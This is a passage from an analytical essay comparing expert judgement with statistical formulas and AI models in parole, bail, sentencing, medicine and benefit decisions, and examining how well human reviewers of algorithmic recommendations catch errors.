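The rule did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both measures. It also gave a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". But about half the men it marked as likely violators did not violate parole, so a parole board that followed the rule, the best forecaster available, would still have held many men needlessly.

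Extra information did not always help the experts. Meehl also discussed a study in which a clerk predicted the grades of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota by putting two numbers per student into an equation (Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). Counsellors who had also interviewed the students were slightly less accurate than the clerk for the men and about as accurate for the women.

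*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the standard summary of this research, pooled 136 studies on human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts. The formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. A later review of 48 predictions, which Recht also reports, favoured the formula in 52 per cent and the expert in 10 per cent. Experts often did about as well as the formulas, but in those cases the formula is still the better choice because it costs less to run.

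More accurate predictions do not always lead to better decisions. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that psychologists compared how accurately doctors and formulas predicted illness, but treatment depends on how probable the illness is. If a patient has a 10 per cent chance of cancer, the most accurate yes-or-no prediction is "no cancer", but a good doctor may still order a scan. These comparisons therefore do not prove that hospitals should require doctors to follow a guideline.

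### Dawes's formula with equal weights

A formula does not have to be sophisticated to beat an expert. Statisticians usually choose the weights that would have predicted past outcomes best. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that a formula could often do without them. It puts each recorded fact on a common scale and adds up the results:

score = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ, where z = (x − m) / s

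Here x is the applicant's value, m is the average for all applicants, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much applicants differ. If a high value is a bad sign, the formula subtracts it.

Robyn Dawes, an American psychologist, gave the example of two applicants for graduate school. One scored 750 on the entrance test and had an average college grade of 3.3, while the other had 680 and 3.7. Suppose that applicants average 650 on the test, with a standard deviation of 75, and 3.5 in their grades, with a standard deviation of 0.25 (these four figures are invented). Measured in standard deviations from the average, the first applicant gets 1.33 for the test and −0.80 for grades, or 0.53 in total. The second gets 0.40 and 0.80, or 1.20, and so ranks higher. If the raw scores were added instead, grades would make almost no difference to the ranking.

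Dawes measured success by the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. Three of his comparisons were:

| Prediction | People | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
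| Later faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights sometimes predict better than fitted ones because weights fitted to a small sample also fit its chance patterns. Dawes thought a statistician might need 15 or 20 past cases for each recorded fact before fitted weights did better than equal weights.

The Oregon comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the admissions committee's correlation of 0.19 comes from only 23 students, all of whom it had admitted. It had already rejected the applicants it thought weakest, so this group was a poor test of its ratings. The formula's correlation of 0.48 is not high either, and accounts for only about 23 per cent of the variation in the students' later ratings. A dean complained about similar figures that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that a weak forecast is still better than a weaker one,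 and that much of a young person's future may be impossible to predict.

Dawes thought experts still had a role, and his advice was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded particular features and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did. The doctors had recognised the features that mattered but combined them poorly. Kuncel (2013) describes the same pattern in earlier reviews, where people were good at collecting information and less good at combining it.

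### Noise between people who judge the same case

Experts lose partly because they are inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use "noise" for unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Where a right answer exists, they divide the error into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

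Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose a patient will need ten days in hospital. Half the doctors predict 11 days and half predict 15. Their average is 13, so their bias is 3 days. Each prediction is 2 days from that average, so their noise is 2 days. The mean squared error is the average of the two squared errors, 1 and 25, which is 13. It equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, 9 + 4. If every doctor said 13 instead, the bias would remain but the mean squared error would fall to 9. The doctors who used to say 11 would do worse, but the others would improve by more.

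A fixed formula gives the same answer to the same file every time, so it has no noise of this kind, but it can still have a large bias. Robodebt's averaging, for example, was consistently wrong about people who moved in and out of work.

Psychologists have even made formulas that copy experts' judgements and predict better than the experts do. In the Illinois study, Dawes reports, researchers fitted a formula to each judge's own predictions. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with actual grades, while the formulas' predictions averaged 0.50. Dawes and a colleague then made 10,000 formulas with random weights, requiring only that each fact count in the right direction, and these averaged 0.51. The copies probably did well because they were consistent, and the judges' particular weights added little.

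Noise matters most to people whose case goes to a single official chosen by chance. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag studied American asylum decisions. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. Differences between the applicants could hardly explain such a gap. We can see that the choice of judge mattered far too much without knowing which applicants deserved asylum.

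The figures do not show which judge was closer to the right rate. A machine that refused every Colombian would have no noise, whatever the right rate was. Consistency is therefore good evidence of accuracy only if other evidence shows that the bias is small.

Researchers have also looked for irrelevant influences on a single judge. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study which found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. A more famous study found that Israeli parole boards were much more likely to grant parole after a meal break. The parole study is weaker evidence, because critics showed that the order of cases was not random and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last.

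### Bail decisions and the missing outcomes

The strongest modern evidence for using a formula comes from bail decisions. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to base this decision on the risk that the defendant would not return to court. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on the defendants' ages, charges and criminal records, but not their race.

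"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates that if its model had chosen which defendants to jail before trial, New York City could have jailed the same number of people and cut missed court dates by about 25 per cent, or jailed about 42 per cent fewer people without any increase in missed court dates. Judges released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

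These estimates have the same problem as Burgess's points. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody observes what he would have done if released. Suppose two men have identical records, but one is drunk and abusive in court and the judge jails him. The model is trained only on the outcome for the other man, who returns as promised, so it rates both men as safe. It would then seem more accurate than the judge because the evidence that would support her decision is missing.

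Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this by comparing lenient and strict judges, who received similar defendants because the courts assigned cases almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 15 miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100 and 12 miss court. The researchers know what happened to all 90 people the lenient judge released, so they can remove the ten the model rates riskiest, as if those ten had been jailed. If six of the ten missed court, 80 people remain, of whom nine missed court. That is three fewer than under the strict judge at the same release rate, and the comparison requires no guesses about people in jail. The model had a similar advantage in the real data.

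The check cannot show that the judges wanted only to prevent missed court dates. A judge might release a risky defendant because the defendant would otherwise lose his job or leave his children with nobody to look after them. Kleinberg and colleagues tested several other aims, such as preventing violent crime and avoiding racial disparity, and the model still did better than the judges, but no data set contains everything a judge might consider.

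The gains were also simulated, and giving judges a score is different from basing the decision on the score alone. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### COMPAS against people from the internet

Other formulas look much less impressive. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program, to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and Wisconsin's highest court has allowed judges to consult it at sentencing. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, compared COMPAS with untrained people. They gave people recruited online short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years.

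The descriptions gave only the defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal record. Participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average. When Dressel and Farid took the majority vote of the 20 people who had judged each defendant, accuracy rose to 67 per cent, which fits the argument about noise because errors in opposite directions cancel out. COMPAS scored 65 per cent. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was as accurate as the majority vote.

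Unlike judges, the participants learned after each answer whether it was right. In 2020, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that people did much worse without this feedback. Formulas also outperformed people when the descriptions contained more information. So although the 2018 result gives good reason to doubt that COMPAS justifies its complexity, it is weak evidence that judges predict as well as formulas do.

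COMPAS is also a clear example of how accuracy can leave a moral question open. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had marked Black defendants as risky about twice as often as white ones. Its maker answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true. Imagine two groups of 100 people, in which 60 per cent of those with a high score reoffend and 30 per cent of those with a low score do:

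| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 60 | 30 |
| High score, but do not reoffend | 24 | 12 |
| Low score, and do not reoffend | 28 | 49 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 46% | 20% |

A given score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, but someone in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high score. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can equalise every such measure, so somebody has to judge which kind of equality matters more. The recorded outcome is also a proxy for reoffending, since it counts arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

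### Language models as judges

Language models can attempt questions that have no recorded outcome, so researchers have begun to compare them with people on judgement in the stricter sense. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling agreed with precedent. Like law students in the earlier experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, whereas the judges were influenced by sympathy and ignored precedent.

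The estimates for the judges are imprecise because there were about eight judges for each version, but the model's behaviour was clearer. Posner and Saran (2025) told GPT-4o to consider sympathy and asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that an AI model drafted and they edited. GPT-4o mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

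It is hard to say whether GPT-4o or the judges did better. GPT-4o did better if a judge's job is only to apply the law. But if the job includes noticing when the law would produce an unjust result, the judges may have done better, or they may just have liked one defendant more. Posner and Saran conclude that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judges are for.

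In a second experiment, Posner and Saran tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5, on which state's law should apply to a case. The judges reached inconsistent results and made some errors, while GPT-5 applied the rules without a mistake, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. They counted every departure from the law as an error, but acknowledged that some legal tests allow discretion, in which case a departure may not be a mistake.

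*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) examined the same tension on a much larger scale, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People tended to balance the legal rule against what seemed just. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to be just. They were also much less noisy than people. All three models are older than the best ones now available, so the result may not hold for newer models, but it shows that a system can be consistent because it ignores a consideration that people weigh.

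Consistency can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases. The researchers did not know the right sentences, so they used the judges' average as a benchmark. All the models came closer to that average than the judges did. The researchers suggest that models can sentence more accurately than judges when given suitable instructions.

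That conclusion doesn't follow, because the study uses the judges' average as the right answer, which assumes that the judges as a group have no bias. Suppose three judges give sentences of 3, 5 and 10 years. Their average is 6 years, and they differ from it by 2.7 years on average. A model that gives 8 years differs from it by only 2, so the study would count the model as more accurate. But if the right sentence is 4 years, the model is wrong by 4 years and the judges by only 2.7 on average. The study does show that the models would reduce disparity, which is valuable in itself.

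In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) found signs of a bias that all the models might share. They asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take and how many hours a 12-year-old can stay home alone. About half the people gave a reasonable figure and half an ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less. They also tended to favour governments and companies, and were closer to the answers of people who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues call these results suggestive, and they asked for a number with no context or reasoning, which is not how a court would use a model. But if every court used similar models, a small bias could affect every case in the same direction, whereas the biases of individual judges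 partly offset each other.

Agreement between models doesn't protect against this. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three recent models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, graded analyses of European human rights cases. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the models' agreement with each other on how comprehensive the analyses were was 0.41, while the people's was only 0.09. The models' grades correlated weakly with the people's combined view, at 0.16 to 0.33. The study treats this as a warning against replacing human graders, but the people agreed with each other so little that their combined view is a poor standard for judging the models.

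AI models have had mixed results on written legal work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored up to 88.4 per cent on the knowledge part of a Polish exam for members of an appeal body, but the models' written judgments cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions and scored below 40 per cent for legal reasoning. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford University experiment in which 16 American law professors rated short answers to contract law questions without knowing who had written them, and preferred the AI's answers to their colleagues'.

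### Language models as doctors

Diagnosis usually has a clear standard, and models do very well at it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises in which the doctor or model had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. Their system, which directed OpenAI's o3 model, was right in about 80 per cent of cases. Experienced doctors from the United States and Britain were right in about 20 per cent of the cases they tried. The doctors could not use reference works or consult colleagues, as they would at work, and the cases were rare ones that a general practitioner might never see. Even allowing for those handicaps, the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

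Treatment decisions are a harder test because patients want different things. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors five cases and asked them what to do next for each patient. On scoring guides written by experts, doctors with their usual resources averaged about 36 per cent, and GPT-4 working alone did better. The guides gave credit for good reasons as well as correct facts, so the trial came closer to testing judgement than a diagnostic quiz does. But the experts had decided beforehand which considerations deserved marks, and a real patient can bring up one that nobody expected, as with the heart patient who wanted to live to see her grandchild.

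### Who decides what counts as accurate

Recht says that limitation applies to much of this research. In his view, Meehl's contest is rigged, because whoever chooses how to score the predictions also decides which method is best. He calls this "metrical determinism", and the mathematical argument for it is short.

Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files, and 30 of them will reoffend. A forecaster gives each man the same probability, p. A common measure called the Brier score squares the difference between that probability and what happens, counting 1 for a man who reoffends and 0 for one who does not. A lower score is better. Her average score is:

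0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p²

The average score is lowest, at 0.21, when the forecast p is 0.3, the group's actual rate of reoffending. An expert who follows baseless hunches and says 0.2 for half the men and 0.4 for the rest scores 0.22. As long as the score is an average and the forecaster knows only what is in the file, her best forecast is the rate of reoffending among men with that file. A statistical formula estimates that rate from past cases.

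Recht's conclusion that formulas beat intuition "almost by definition" goes slightly too far. The proof shows that the best forecast is a rate, but nobody knows the rate for future prisoners. An expert could in principle estimate it as well as a formula, and it took experiments to show that experts usually don't. A formula can also do badly if the world changes. Recht notes that some medical risk scores become unreliable within years but stay in use for decades.

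Meehl considered cases where an expert knows something that is not in the file. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the table. Meehl accepted this, but said that somebody should count how often experts are right when they claim to have noticed an exception, which is a fair demand if the aim is prediction.

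Accuracy is harder to measure when nobody has agreed on the aim. To measure it for the woman who needs care at home, the office would first have to choose an outcome, perhaps the number of claimants who go to hospital within a year. A formula could then find the hours of care that prevent the most admissions, and would probably do better than the caseworkers by that measure. But the woman might reject the measure. If she refused some of the help to keep strangers out of her house, then fell and went to hospital, the office would record a failure, although she had knowingly taken that risk.

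Recht develops this argument in his book *The Irrational Decision* (2026). In a review, Kun (2026) lists Recht's conditions for a mathematical solution. The goal must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, the problem must be one that can be stated as optimisation, and the people concerned must agree that such a solution is good enough. One of Recht's examples is an early attempt to calculate the cheapest adequate diet. In BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, he recalls that the answer was flour, navy beans, cabbage and evaporated milk, which nobody would call a diet. The arithmetic was correct, but the researchers had not included people's enjoyment of food in the formula. Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational* summarises Recht's view as the claim that human choices determine every optimisation problem.

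Kun largely agrees with Recht but complains that computers have little to do with the book's argument, since most of the failures it describes could have happened with pencil and paper. Computers also have little to do with Meehl's evidence, because Burgess's method only required counting to 21. Recht's objection therefore applies as much to a points table on paper as to an AI model. Part of the objection doesn't apply to a language model, since the woman can tell it what she wants and it doesn't need a fixed list of outcomes. But anyone who claims that the model decides better than a caseworker still has to say what "better" means.

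Choosing the aim first can also help people who disagree. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and civil liberties groups feared worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets. Dawes describes how two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much each factor should count, so the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the current one and was less likely to injure people, so nobody had to decide how much injury a gain in stopping power was worth. Everyone accepted it. Most disputes about values have no such solution, but people need to separate the facts from the aims to find out whether theirs does.

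### The tests that people rarely take

Recht's objection limits what has been shown about formulas, but it isn't evidence that people judge well where standards are unclear, which researchers have seldom tested. Many people insisted to Dawes that experts would beat formulas if the experts were better, the periods longer or the outcomes more important. He called this an "argument from a vacuum" because they had produced no examples in 25 years. In one study, 5 of 29 clinical psychologists beat a formula with equal weights, and none beat one with fitted weights.

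Experience may also make experts overconfident. Dawes described a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, serves them less attentively and gets the small tip he predicted. A caseworker may instead get no feedback at all. If she awards too little care, the claimant may cope badly at home without her ever finding out. After 20 years she may have made thousands of decisions and learned almost nothing about which ones were wrong.

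Researchers can test judgement without knowing the right answer. They can give an official the same file twice, some months apart, or change a fact that should not matter, such as the claimant's name. They can check whether she applies the reasons she gave in one case to the next. They can also ask experienced colleagues to compare anonymous decisions by people and machines, although the colleagues may prefer the better-written ones. Each test covers only part of judgement, and an official who refused every claim could pass the consistency tests.

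A benefit office could run some of these tests before buying any software. It could take 50 old care claims, remove the names and have two caseworkers decide each one separately. If their awards usually differed by an hour or two a week, a formula would have little inconsistency to remove. If they often differed by ten hours, claimants' care would depend heavily on which caseworker decided the claim, and the office could not defend its current method just by calling it judgement.

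## What a human reviewer adds to a machine's recommendation

An office that doubts both its caseworkers and its software often combines them. The software makes a recommendation, and a caseworker checks it before anyone acts on it. The caseworker can catch the software's mistakes, but she can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the combination isn't necessarily safer than the software alone.

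### When a second look reduces errors

Suppose software decides 1,000 claims under clear rules and gets 100 of them wrong. A caseworker reviews all 1,000 decisions. She corrects 30 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 5 per cent of the right ones. Her review removes 30 errors but adds 45 among the 900 decisions that were right. The error rate rises from 10 to 11.5 per cent, although she was six times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one.

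In general, if the software's error rate is e, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share w of its right answers, the final error rate is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

This is lower than e only if ce is greater than (1 − e)w, or in other words if:

c / w > (1 − e) / e

When the software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one to reduce errors. When it is wrong in 2 per cent, she must be more than 49 times as likely. The caseworker in the example would cut a 20 per cent error rate to 18 per cent, but she would raise a 2 per cent error rate to 6.3 per cent. So a useful reviewer can become harmful as the software improves, without getting any worse at her job.

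For yes-or-no decisions, the condition is simply that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. Here she made 75 overrides, and 30 were right. An office could check this by auditing a sample of overrides. It would learn much less from her rate of agreement with the software. She agreed in 925 of the 1,000 cases, while a colleague who approved everything unread would agree in all of them and leave fewer errors.

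But some errors matter more than others. If the reviewer mostly reverses wrongful refusals and occasionally allows a small overpayment, the office may accept more errors in total. In the example, review is worthwhile if the average error she corrects does more than one and a half times as much harm as the average error she makes.

The same caseworker could also do better by reviewing different files. Suppose the software marks 200 claims as uncertain and gets 80 of them wrong, along with 20 of the other 800. If she reviews only the uncertain claims with the same skill, she corrects 24 errors and adds 6, and the error rate falls to 8.2 per cent. But nobody reviews the 20 errors among the claims the software did not mark.

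This arithmetic works only where the standards are clear. Decisions about how many hours of home care to grant lack clear standards, so nobody can count how many overrides were correct. An override may also be the only point at which anyone judges the claimant's particular case.

### Experiments with people and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

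The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. Two of the tasks in the table below come from experiments with the same design and kind of participants. The third comes from a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to OpenAI's GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and AI, describes the trial.

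| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds (accuracy) | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Diagnosing written cases (median score) | 92% | 74% | 76% |

The AI got 27 in 100 bird pictures wrong, while people and the AI together got 10 wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes. With the hotel reviews, people changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

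Public offices often buy software because they expect it to outperform their staff, but where it did, adding a human reviewer tended to make the results less accurate. Two popular remedies, showing the reviewer an explanation or the AI's level of confidence, made no significant difference on average.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, as Cooley did with his lathe. Their average result was positive but too imprecise to rely on, so they hardly test his proposal. They also predate today's models, and their results varied widely.

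Trials with language models have given mixed results. In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores, although GPT-4 alone did much better than the doctors. Nobody measured why, but the doctors may have asked it poor questions or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. In Ethan Goh and colleagues' 2025 trial of treatment decisions, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those who could not, and took about two minutes longer per case. The doctors who could use GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Current models are stronger than GPT-4, which makes it harder for a doctor to improve the accuracy of their answers by reviewing them.

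The best evidence that AI helps professionals comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. But the trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the AI's performance.

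### Following advice that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Sánchez describes experiments on both errors. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. In another experiment, ten British readers found 71 per cent of certain cancers unaided but only 39 per cent when they used an AI system that had missed those cancers.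 Both experiments show that experts can be misled, but they contained far more machine errors than a screening clinic would tolerate, so they can't show how often this happens at work.

Reviewers trained to use AI can still be misled by it. In another trial, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course in using AI diagnosed six cases with a language model's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

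People also follow wrong advice from other people. When researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert, the advice misled them about equally. In Dutch experiments on public decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They deferred to the prediction no more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from an expert.

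A second Dutch experiment found *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third experiment, with civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination. The experiments are therefore better evidence of selective adherence among the public than among officials.

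An average can hide selective adherence, so an office could easily overlook it. If equal numbers of errors affect two groups, a reviewer who corrects 50 per cent of the errors for one group and 10 per cent for the other has an overall correction rate of 30 per cent.

### Judges and child-welfare screeners

People in experiments know that nobody will go to prison because of their answers. In the early 2000s, courts in the US state of Virginia began giving judges a score for the risk that a nonviolent offender would reoffend. The aim was to keep low-risk offenders out of jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff, so the two groups differed little except in the recommendation. Offenders recommended for an alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less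 likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

The score influenced judges, but fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative got one. The judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

This is partly because the judges had a different aim. Young people reoffend more often, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they think young offenders are less to blame. Introducing the score raised young offenders' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 points. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would count much of this leniency as error, as some studies of bail decisions may have done.

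Here review did preserve judgement, but it left other defendants worse off. The later version by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimates that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced incarceration overall, though it would have lengthened sentences for the young. Some of the judges' leniency was also less principled. In the courts that responded most to the score, racial disparities grew, partly because judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score.

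Bail decisions in Kentucky show a similar pattern. Albright (2023) found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges ignored these recommendations more often for Black defendants, and the reform did not increase releases overall.

Human review looks more promising at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If the risk that a child will be taken into care scores 18 or more, the software labels the investigation "mandatory", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case. The county later discovered that a fault had caused some scores to be calculated from wrong data,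 often zeros in place of the correct values.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Screeners investigated 66 per cent of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. They did better when the fault made a family look safer than it was. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. The underestimated cases they investigated were also much more likely to lead to services for the family.

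The screeners were clearly not just following the score. But De-Arteaga and colleagues call a score "wrong" when it differs from the one the model would have produced with the right data, and the screeners could still look up that data themselves. The study shows that people can notice errors in a score's inputs. It is weaker evidence that they can recognise when a correctly calculated score is misleading about a family.

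### Why some reviewers catch more errors than others

The Allegheny screeners had spoken to the caller, so they had information that the score left out. A radiologist who rechecks a mammogram has only the same image as the software, so she has to interpret it better to add anything. In the benefit office, a caseworker who has visited the claimant may know that the claimant's daughter is exhausted, while a colleague who sees only the completed questionnaire has no more information than the software did.

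Some advice is also much easier to check. When software draws a box around a possible growth in the bowel, the doctor can look at that spot, whereas properly checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI support has helped more with detection than with diagnosis. The trials are consistent with this explanation, but none of them tested it.

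Checking takes time, and earlier research links time pressure to overreliance. A caseworker with 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If the software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, she will see about one error a day. Even a conscientious person will find it hard to read the fiftieth file as if the software might have got it wrong.

A reviewer may also see an error and let it stand because correcting it would mean extra work and questions from a manager, as in the housing council. Albright argues that recommendations change decisions partly by changing such incentives. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can put part of the blame on the algorithm only if it recommended release. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. An office can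 therefore make overrides rare without forbidding them. But a moderate obstacle need not have this effect. In Allegheny, where overrides needed a supervisor's approval, screeners still declined to investigate a third of the "mandatory" cases.

A reviewer's judgement may also depend on whether she forms it before or after seeing the recommendation. A caseworker who has written down ten hours before she sees a recommendation of four has a disagreement to resolve. If she sees the four first, she may think five is generous. Sánchez proposes that doctors form their own view before consulting the system, but says nobody has shown how this affects patients. It would also take up much of the time the software was meant to save, which is probably why few offices work that way.

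### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Many laws and policies address concerns about government algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such rules can do harm. People usually can't provide the protection expected of them, so the rules create a false sense of security. An agency can then adopt a system that would have been unacceptable without a reviewer, even though the reviewer will not correct its faults.

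The rules also shift blame onto the reviewer. In the opening example, the caseworker missed 70 of the software's errors, and each of those decisions now carries her approval. When a claimant complains, the agency can say that an official made the decision. But the managers who bought the system and the company that built it had much more control over the 70 errors than she did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

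The Allegheny study is one reply, because it shows that reviewers can sometimes do what the rules expect. Green does not need to deny this. The screeners had independent information, relevant experience and the practical freedom to disagree, and a rule that merely requires a human reviewer guarantees none of these. (What counts as meaningful involvement is partly a legal question.)

Another reply is that abolishing weak human review while keeping the algorithm could leave people worse off, as the complaints about Australian home care suggest. An override might be worth having for a few severe cases even if reviewers did not improve the average decision. This is a good argument against removing the reviewer, but it doesn't answer Green's complaint that the reviewer's presence helped the agency justify the system.

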